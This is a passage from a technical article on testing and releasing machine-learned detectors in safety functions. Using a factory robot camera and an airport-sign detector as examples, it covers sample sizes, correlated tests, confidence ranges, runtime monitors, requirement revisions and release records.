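For small values of p, this is roughly 3/p.

| Miss rate to rule out | Independent samples without a miss |
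|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

The 95% means that a detector with a miss rate of 10% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that a detector that passes is 95% likely to have a miss rate below 10%, because that probability also depends on what the team knew before the test.

Good detectors often fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 5%, half the limit, would get through 29 samples without a miss only 23% of the time. For the same confidence, the team needs 46 samples if it allows one miss and 61 if it allows two. It has to choose how many misses to allow before testing, because a team that keeps adding samples until the result looks acceptable no longer has 95% confidence.

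The team needs more test data when every condition needs its own result. Testing the traffic-sign detector on 29 stop signs in each of the 918 remaining combinations of conditions would take 26,622 signs, but the data set has roughly 1,200 images per sign class. Even with that many signs, if the detector missed exactly 10% of signs in every combination, about 43 combinations would pass by luck. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5%, the team would need 94 signs per combination, or about 86,000 in total.

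The opposite error, failing a good detector, would be more common. A detector that missed only 1% of signs in every combination would still fail the no-miss test in about 232 of the 918. The teams could merge combinations, allow a few misses with larger samples, or reserve the strictest tests for the conditions with the greatest risk. The robot camera is much easier to test because standing and crouching, by day and in the evening, make only four combinations, which need 116 independent samples in total.

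### Pai's 26,393 samples

Pai calculates a different sample size for the airport-sign detector, one that shows how close a measured miss rate is to the true one. The network may miss up to 10% of the test images, and its true miss rate may be up to 12.4%. Pai takes half the gap between the two, 1.2 percentage points, as the tolerance ε. The probability δ that the measured and true rates differ by more than this may be at most 1 in 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then gives the number of independent samples:

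N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

This is far more than 29 because the tolerance is narrow, the confidence is 99.9% and the inequality holds for any error distribution. Pai calls the figure a pessimistic worst case and suggests other methods could reduce it. For example, the usual normal approximation gives about 6,800 samples for a miss rate near 10%. The tolerance matters even more, because halving it quadruples the sample size.

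A camera that takes ten images a second produces 26,393 images in 44 minutes, but they wouldn't be 26,393 independent samples. Pai accepts that successive images of a sign are correlated, and that the network's answers are therefore correlated too.

Even so, Pai uses the binomial formula, which assumes independence, to set the limit on misses. This can be defended because the team uses the formula only to choose the requirements. The team must then test the finished component on correlated images against every requirement, including the limit of 2 unconfirmed signs in 10,000 taxi operations, and can't use the formula to show that the component has met that limit.

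This argument is sound as long as the original limit stays in the test plan, because a network that never detects one sign in ten would fail 500 times as often as the limit allows. To test the limit directly, the team needs about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a failure for 95% confidence, or about 34,500 for 99.9%. This test is about as large as Pai's sample, and its result is valid no matter how strongly the images within each approach are correlated.

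### How repetition weakens a successful test

Correlation between tests can also make a good result misleading. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two numbers: the overall failure probability x and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. The probability of N tests without a failure is:

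P(no failures) = (1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ) · x / (1 − x))ᴺ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the tests are independent. The table applies the formula to a detector that misses 10% of samples.

| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Chance of 29 samples without a miss | Samples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 4.7% | 29 |
| 50% | 18% | 52 |
| 90% | 66% | 260 |
| 100% | 90% | No number is enough |

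In the last row, the detector's first result repeats forever, so later tests add no information. For video, 90% is quite plausible. It means a run of misses lasts ten images on average, or one second at the robot camera's rate.

A team seldom knows λ in advance, so Salako and Zhao let assessors state how strongly they doubt independence, then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with those doubts. They apply the method to a nuclear power plant's safety-protection system and find that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

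*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that assuming tests are independent sometimes makes little or no difference and sometimes makes a difference too large to ignore. It also describes cases in which a record without failures gives less confidence than a record with some. One possible reason is that a few isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster, whereas a record without failures leaves open the possibility that the tests never reached the situations in which the system fails repeatedly.

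### What to count as one sample

The teams can count frames, people or encounters, and each count measures something different. An encounter is one complete approach to the arm or one stay beside it.

| One sample | What the test can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A frame | Miss rate per image | Neighbouring frames are nearly identical |
| A person | Share of people whom the network often or always misses | The same person may stand in one test and crouch in the next |
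| An encounter | Probability of failure per demand | Encounters with the same person on the same day may be alike |

The encounter is the best unit for the final test because it corresponds to a demand on the safety function. The Fraunhofer study counts labelled people in frames, averaging three per frame, so its 7,532 labels almost certainly come from far fewer independent encounters. Herd and colleagues also count each labelled person as one trial in CUBICS, although they acknowledge failures may cluster within a situation.

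Even encounters aren't fully independent if the same few workers take part in all of them. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size with a simple formula:

Effective samples = N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here m is the number of encounters per person, and ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 to 1. If ten workers each approach the arm 100 times and ρ is 0.2, the 1,000 approaches provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. If 100 workers each approach it ten times, they provide as much as about 357. The robot team should therefore invite people from other departments, with different heights and work clothes, before asking the same volunteers to repeat their approaches.

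### Testing on recorded sequences

To test encounters, the team records each one from before the person enters the monitored area until after they leave. It keeps all the frames in order, including those where the person is barely visible. It puts all recordings of one person on one day into the same part of the data to prevent data leakage. The team then runs the complete software on each recording, with the confidence threshold and confirmation rule that the robot will use.

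The rule for counting failures has to match the machine. For the robot camera, an approach fails if it contains eight misses in a row, and a stay fails if it contains 20. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a study of how computer faults affect object detectors, counts an error as persistent if it stays in roughly the same place for at least 10 of 15 frames, which need not be consecutive. The 15 frames cover a critical reaction time of half a second at 30 frames a second. This rule suits software that needs several detections before it acts, but it would be too strict for the robot, because a single detection stops the arm.

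The team can also use the sequences to check easily whether misses are independent, by comparing the miss rate in frames that follow a miss with the overall miss rate. If the network misses 12% of frames overall but 80% of the frames that follow a miss, the errors clearly repeat. Long runs of misses are even stronger evidence. If misses were independent at a rate of 12%, eight in a row would occur in about 4 of every 100 million approaches, so a single such run among 1,000 test approaches would be enough to reject the assumption of independence.

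The safety engineer should look at the recording of every long run, because what caused the run matters more than how it changes the average. If the person was carrying a large box, the teams have found a triggering condition. They can then record other people carrying large boxes and measure how often the network fails.

### Stating how uncertain a result is

A test report should give a range as well as a percentage. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) trained a network to classify German traffic signs. It recognised 470 of 480 images of construction signs, a recall of 98%. From the number of images alone, they calculate a 95% confidence interval of 95.6% to 99.1% and advise using the lower end for safety. Their formula actually gives 96.2% to 98.9% at 95% confidence, and the published range matches 99% confidence. The difference is small, but a safety engineer who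 has to defend the lower end needs to know its confidence level.

They then widen the range with subjective logic, a way of calculating with incomplete evidence. It divides each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Uncertainty follows the same formula as in CUBICS, and the rest is split between belief and disbelief in proportion to successes and failures.

Teams can use a second judgement to reduce the weight they give the first. Herd and Burton lower their cautious estimate of recall to 94% because the network's confidence scores are slightly inaccurate. They also examine how well the test data cover the ODD. The estimate drops to 91% if the data cover 99% of the specified combinations of conditions, and to 70% if they cover 90%.

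The effect of coverage is a useful warning, because high recall is weak evidence of performance in untested conditions. The reduction for inaccurate scores is harder to justify, since the number of misses at a fixed threshold is the same whether or not the scores are accurate. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still have to examine how well the resulting ranges reflect real statistical uncertainty.

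The calculation also assumes that the images are independent. If the 480 images showed 16 signs, with 30 images of each, all ten misses could involve the same sign. The network would then have trouble with one sign out of 16, and the same method would put the share of signs the network reads without trouble between 71% and 99%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) uses subjective logic to judge whether a learned function meets its safety requirements. It combines judgements about the function with judgements about the evidence, so a requirement can have weak support despite a good test result. Pai notes that the paper proposes using such evaluations to set target values but doesn't explain how.

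Later work continues the calculation after deployment. CUBICS does this for each situation, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) does it for confidence in the whole safety argument. However, Herd and colleagues point out that CUBICS gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so it can become overconfident if the detector's performance changes.

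The robot team could report, "We observed no failures in 300 approaches by 100 people in evening light with network version 4. If the approaches are independent, the upper limit on the failure probability is 1% at 95% confidence." The team should also report the estimated effect of counting each person three times. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 approaches provide as much information as about 214 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 1.4%.

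### Where testing alone can't reach the target

For some targets, the teams can collect enough evidence by testing. For others, they would need centuries.

| Target | Evidence without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Airport signs: 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations | About 15,000 taxi operations |
| Fraunhofer robot cell: 1 failure in 100,000 hours | About 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
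| SIL 2: 1 failure in a million hours | About 3 million hours, or 342 years |
| Robot camera's network: 5 failures in 100 million approaches | About 60 million approaches, or 680 years at ten an hour |

Many machines can share the testing. Herd and colleagues suggest running learned components in shadow mode, in which the software processes real data but doesn't control the machine. If 1,500 robots each worked 4,000 hours a year, the network could process 60 million approaches in that time while existing light barriers protected the workers. The teams would have to show that the factories are similar enough to combine their results. If they retrained the network, they would have to run the new version on recordings from the first test or start again.

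They would also need to know when the network had missed someone. Light barriers could register each approach, and software could search the recordings for suspicious gaps. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) describes a method that follows movement between images to find where a detector has lost a pedestrian. The method gives promising results even without labels, but in that case it would probably overlook a person the detector never found, because it checks detections along a pedestrian's track.

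Evidence from before the test can reduce the number of samples needed. In the Bayesian approach that Salako and Zhao use, an assessor who knows that a system's developers had to meet SIL 3 might start with 90% confidence that the system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. Test results then raise or lower that confidence. A learned model has no comparable development record that assessors widely accept, so the robot teams would find it hard to justify such a starting point.

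Kurzidem and colleagues conclude that measurements alone are not enough, partly because there are too few test samples. They add evidence about particular properties of the model. For example, a team could require that a very small amount of image noise cause no more than 0.01% new errors. Such a test can show that a network is fragile, but it cannot show whether the network misses a crouching worker in clear images.

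Adding a second way of detecting people can reduce the amount of testing much further. Suppose the network fails on 1 in 10,000 approaches, and a motion detector fails on 1 in 2,000 of the approaches that the network misses. Together they fail on 5 in 100 million, which is the limit. To support the first figure, the team would need about 30,000 approaches without a network failure. To support the second, it would need about 6,000 approaches that the network misses and the motion detector catches.

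Those 6,000 cases would hardly ever occur by chance, so the team would have to stage most of them with crates, unusual clothing and awkward postures. It can't test the motion detector only on ordinary approaches, because the detector and the network may fail for related reasons. A person crouching to tie a shoe is difficult for the network and also moves very little. Some of the staged scenes should therefore include a crouching worker who keeps completely still.

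## Revising requirements and deciding on release

Suppose that in its final test the robot camera detects 85% of crouching people by day and 30% in the evening, but the requirement is at least 88% in every condition. The arm would fail to stop in about 29 of every 10,000 approaches. The signed test plan rules out releasing this version, so the teams have to decide what to change.

The team should first find out why the network missed those people. Annotators may not have drawn boxes around kneeling workers, the bench may hide them, or the training set may contain too few evening images. Kurzidem and colleagues allow engineers to make the fix in any part of the system, preferably where they can implement it easily and correctly. Any change then has to go through another round of development and evaluation.

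| Response | Who must agree | What to test again | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training data | Machine-learning team, safety engineer | Every condition, on recordings that nobody used to diagnose the failure | Recall drops in a condition that used to pass |
| Another model | Both teams, computing engineer | Every condition, processing time and confidence threshold | Unknown weaknesses replace known ones |
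| Second sensor or non-learned backup | Safety engineer, system engineer | Each channel, and cases that are hard for both | One cause disables both |
| Runtime monitor | Both teams, system engineer | Share of misses it catches in each condition, needless stops, delay | Staff rely on warnings that don't come |
| Narrower ODD | Safety engineer, factory manager, workshop staff | The device that enforces the limit | People work outside the limit |
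| Lower speed | Safety engineer, system engineer, factory manager | Stopping time | Someone raises the speed again to recover output |
| Revised requirement | Safety engineer, whoever accepts the risk | The calculation from the safety target, then the model on fresh data | The threshold fits the model instead of the hazard |

### What each response would do for the robot

The obvious remedy is to train on more evening recordings, but retraining can change the network's behaviour in all conditions. A machine-learning engineer interviewed by Saeeda and Abraham accepted a regression if a more important improvement elsewhere justified it. In a safety function, the safety engineer has to judge whether the improvement is more important, and a minimum recall for each condition limits how much recall the team can give up in any of them.

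Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing, and the team tests five such models on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. If the team reuses the same recordings instead, developers who have studied the failures can tune the next model to those failures. The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which BMW used for a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams, recommends restricting developers' access to the validation data.

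The same framework illustrates the use of additional sensors with a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. Allowing for the uncertainty in these counts, the combined system should fail in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters if the sensors fail independently. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 100,000 successful stops. But if heavy rain caused two sensors to miss the same pedestrian in one of every 1,000 encounters, the system would fail about 90 times as often as calculated.

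The factory could also narrow the ODD by keeping all the lights on. If the network then performed as well in the evening as it does by day, the arm would fail to stop in about 2.6 of every 100 million approaches, roughly half the limit. This assumes that misses are independent and that the lamps light the floor as well as daylight does. The system engineer would have to add a light sensor that stops the arm below 150 lux, and test what happens when that sensor fails, because an instruction in the manual wouldn't prevent someone from turning off a light.

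Recall for crouching people would still be 85%, below the 88% minimum. Slowing the arm could close this gap. If the arm stopped in 0.3 seconds instead of 0.7, the network would have 12 images instead of eight, and the minimum recall would drop to about 75%. Lower speed alone would not be enough in the evening, because with 30% recall the network would need 48 images, or almost five seconds, to stay within the limit. It also would not protect a worker who kneels beside the arm after it has stopped, because the arm could restart too early.

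BMW's framework describes a similar choice, with illustrative numbers. Other vehicles stick out into the automated car's lane, and in simulation this causes injuries above a certain severity at a rate of 1.1 per million hours, about ten times the rate allowed for all scenarios together. Filtering the sensor signals less would make the car brake sooner but also cause more false braking. A lower general speed limit would make the automated driving function unavailable too often. Data from customers' cars then show that the vehicles stick out because of congestion in the next lane, so the developers limit the car's speed relative to that lane. This keeps the risk within the allowed rate and slows the car only where the hazard arises.

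### A monitor that predicts missed people

A runtime monitor is meant to detect when the detector has failed, without changing the detector itself. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes one built for the detector YOLOv8. A second, general-purpose vision network called DINO processes the same image. Additional trained layers turn the internal signals of the two networks into two lists of 64 numbers. The lists should be similar when YOLOv8 has found everyone in the image and different when it has missed someone. If the similarity is too low, the monitor rejects the image.

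When the monitor rejects an image, the machine can stop or signal for help, although the monitor doesn't find the person the detector missed. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor rejects 5% of the images in which the detector found everyone (a 5% false-alarm rate), then measured recall among the images the monitor accepted.

| Test images | Recall without the monitor | Recall among accepted images |
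|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of six changed domains | 29.1% | 34.2% |

The six domains include bad weather but also cartoons, sketches, paintings, crafts and tattoos, so the weather result is more relevant to a car or a robot than the average across all six. The paper's conclusion reports 85% recall for both familiar and new domains, which contradicts its results for the new ones.

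A safety engineer needs to know what share of the missed people the monitor catches. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report how many images it rejected, but their recall figures imply a minimum for that share. The rejected images must have contained at least 67% of the missed people in ordinary photographs and at least 22% in bad weather.

Suppose a monitor for the robot camera caught 67% of the misses, independently from one image to the next. The chance that a worker crouching in the evening goes unnoticed for eight images would drop from 5.8% to about 8 in a million. If the monitor caught only 22%, the chance would be 0.8%. Even the better result is about eight times the limit once the team allows for how often people crouch in the evening. If the monitor fails on the same crouching worker in every image, it provides no protection.

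False alarms would be a more immediate problem. A 5% false-alarm rate would mean about 14,400 rejected images in an eight-hour shift, but the workshop accepts only one needless stop. The robot could wait for several rejections in a row before stopping, but this would delay the stop and lower the share of misses that the monitor catches. The study's ordinary test photographs contain four people on average, so they are a poor guide to the monitor's behavior in an empty workshop. Running a second large network adds further delay, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

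### When a lower requirement is justified

Suppose the teams can't change the lighting or the speed, and retraining brings recall to 85% in every condition. Lowering the requirement from 88% to 85% would turn a SIL 2 function into a SIL 1 function. With eight images per approach and ten approaches an hour, the network would fail about 2.6 times per million hours. Its share of the safety target is 0.5 failures per million hours, and the limit for the whole function is 1.

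A different revision could be justified if the factory counted approaches for a month and found four an hour instead of ten. The network could then fail more often per approach without exceeding its hourly limit, so the required recall would drop from 88% to about 86%. This change could be justified because the new evidence comes from outside the failed test and the calculation still starts from the same safety target. The network's 85% recall would still be too low, and the factory would have to keep checking that approaches stay at or below four an hour.

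New evidence can also make a requirement stricter. According to BMW's framework, estimated risk usually falls as developers replace cautious assumptions with data, but sometimes it rises. A team that reviews only the assumptions that make a requirement hard to meet can therefore end up with one that is too lenient, even if each revision is correct. The framework also lets developers move part of the risk budget from one scenario to another, within limits.

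Kurzidem and colleagues list choosing more suitable metrics as one possible response. This is reasonable if the old metric counted harmless misses, such as failing to detect people behind a fence. But changing the metric doesn't improve the camera's detection, so the team should report the result under both metrics.

The robotaxi company Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle, according to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a 2025 paper by its employees Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues. A revised requirement also needs a documented reason. Hawkins explains that under ISO/PAS 8800, developers have to trace each refined requirement to its source and justify that it is reasonable for ensuring safety or preventing a known weakness. The fact that a model achieved 85% would not by itself justify setting the requirement at that level.

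### What to report to the system team

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the team responsible for the wider system if the AI system doesn't fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them only in part of its input space (the range of inputs it may receive). Developers must also list the known insufficiencies and the parts of the input space where each one occurs.

If the robot's network reaches only 85% for crouching people in any lighting, the remedy has to work at all hours, such as a slower arm or another sensor. If the retrained network reaches 92% by day but only 60% in the evening, the system engineer may be able to solve the problem by keeping the lights on.

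The system engineer needs more detail than "Performance is reduced in the evening." A useful report on the original network might read: "Below 150 lux at floor level, the network misses a crouching person within three metres in 70% of images. If misses are independent, it misses one in 17 such people for the whole approach, and it gives no warning." From this, the engineer can work out where to set the light sensor and see why a few more images won't help enough.

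In Hawkins's traffic-sign example, the developers might ask the vehicle team to accept that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog. The vehicle team would then have to decide how the car measures fog and what it does when the fog is too thick. If the team can't solve these problems, the car can't enforce the limit.

Someone also has to respond to the report. Waymo assesses the safety risk of every requirement that has not passed verification. If a risk remains above "very low" after mitigation, the company declares it an escalated issue, sets a deadline for resolving it, and requires review and approval. A small robot project could do the same with a shared list, as long as the machine-learning team can't close an entry without the safety engineer.

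### When specifications fall behind the model

A correct report can go out of date within weeks. Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025 about changing requirements for machine-learned perception in vehicles. They use the term "requirements debt" for incomplete, inconsistent or outdated requirements that someone will have to fix later.

Specifications, tests and risk analyses can become outdated during development. Developers may retrain a model or add an ability, such as predicting where a pedestrian will walk, without updating the specification or pass criteria. New versions may arrive faster than testers can check them, creating a backlog. When a new camera or lidar changes the resolution, range or field of view, the new values may not reach every design and test document. Methods of risk analysis can also change, and one software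 engineer said that the same analysis can then give different scores.

Old safety evidence may therefore no longer apply after the system changes. Suppose the factory replaces the robot's camera with one that has the same number of pixels but a 90-degree field of view instead of 60. A worker in the middle of the image would appear about 42% smaller. "Recall of at least 88% within three metres" would still be the right requirement, but the old test results would no longer show that the network meets it.

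Saeeda and Abraham recommend a debt register that lists overdue tests and gaps in compliance. For a safety function, the teams should also agree which overdue entries block a release. Each test result should record the versions of the network, sensor settings and requirement it applies to, so that anyone can see when one of them has changed.

The study is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. The researchers chose participants deliberately, mostly from the Swedish automotive industry, and acknowledge that the results can't be generalised statistically. They refer to 13 companies, but their participant list contains only 11 different ones. Many of the published quotations show only that technology and expectations change. The conclusion that documents then fall behind depends largely on how the researchers interpreted the interviews. They also didn't measure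 whether outdated requirements led to failures.

### Who approves the release, and on what terms

At Waymo, the specialists responsible for each evaluation method propose targets and report the results. A committee of senior leaders reviews their reports and drafts a recommendation, and a safety board makes the decision. Separate staff write and challenge the safety case. The robot project needs fewer people, but the person who trained the network should not also accept the remaining risk.

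The board also decides how to release the software. It can leave dense fog out of the ODD, introduce the new version to part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage or allow less driving in a city with more uncertain conditions. After release, another team monitors the fleet and can suspend the service.

Favarò and colleagues publish none of the numerical targets, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the process is. Waymo combines 12 criteria by judgement, and no single criterion automatically blocks a release, although individual events have blocked releases. The robot teams have a fixed safety target for one function, so they can use a simpler rule and refuse any release that does not meet it.

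### The release record

The final document links each hazard to the evidence and to the people who have to act on it. It needs one row per hazard, or several if the conditions differ. The example below is one row, printed vertically for readability. It assumes the factory has slowed the arm and kept the lights on, and that light barriers still protect the workers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The moving arm strikes a worker who approaches in a crouch |
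| Metric | Share of approaches in which the network misses the worker in 12 images in a row |
| Threshold | 5 in 100 million approaches, and recall of at least 75% in every condition |
| Conditions | At least 150 lux at floor level, worker moving at up to 2 m/s, arm stopping within 0.3 seconds, network version 5 |
| Result with uncertainty | No failures in 600 approaches by 200 people; upper limit 0.7% at 95% confidence, allowing for repeated approaches by the same people; recall 85% |
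| Known weaknesses | Crouching workers below 150 lux; workers largely hidden by a crate |
| Mitigation | Arm stops below 150 lux; a worker must press a button to restart it; light barriers remain in use |
| Decision | Shadow mode only |
| Person responsible | The plant's safety engineer, by name |
| Changes that reopen the decision | New network, camera, lens or confidence threshold; faster arm; different lighting; parts stored on the floor; more than ten approaches an hour; any run of 12 misses |

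The result is consistent with meeting the threshold but far too weak to prove it, because the upper limit is 140,000 times the threshold. A row with only "0 failures: passed" would hide this gap. If the row includes both figures, the safety engineer can see why the light barriers have to stay until the team has much more evidence or an independent backup.

The last field is easiest to agree on before anyone wants to make a change. Makers of medical devices in the United States can do this formally under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final but non-binding guidance. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a company can describe future updates to its AI software in advance, together with the data, tests and acceptance criteria for each. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those updates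 without a new submission, but it needs one for any change that is outside the plan or can't meet the criteria. The robot teams could likewise allow retraining with more images from the same camera, provided that the new version passes every test on fresh recordings. Any other change to the network would go back to the people who signed the record.
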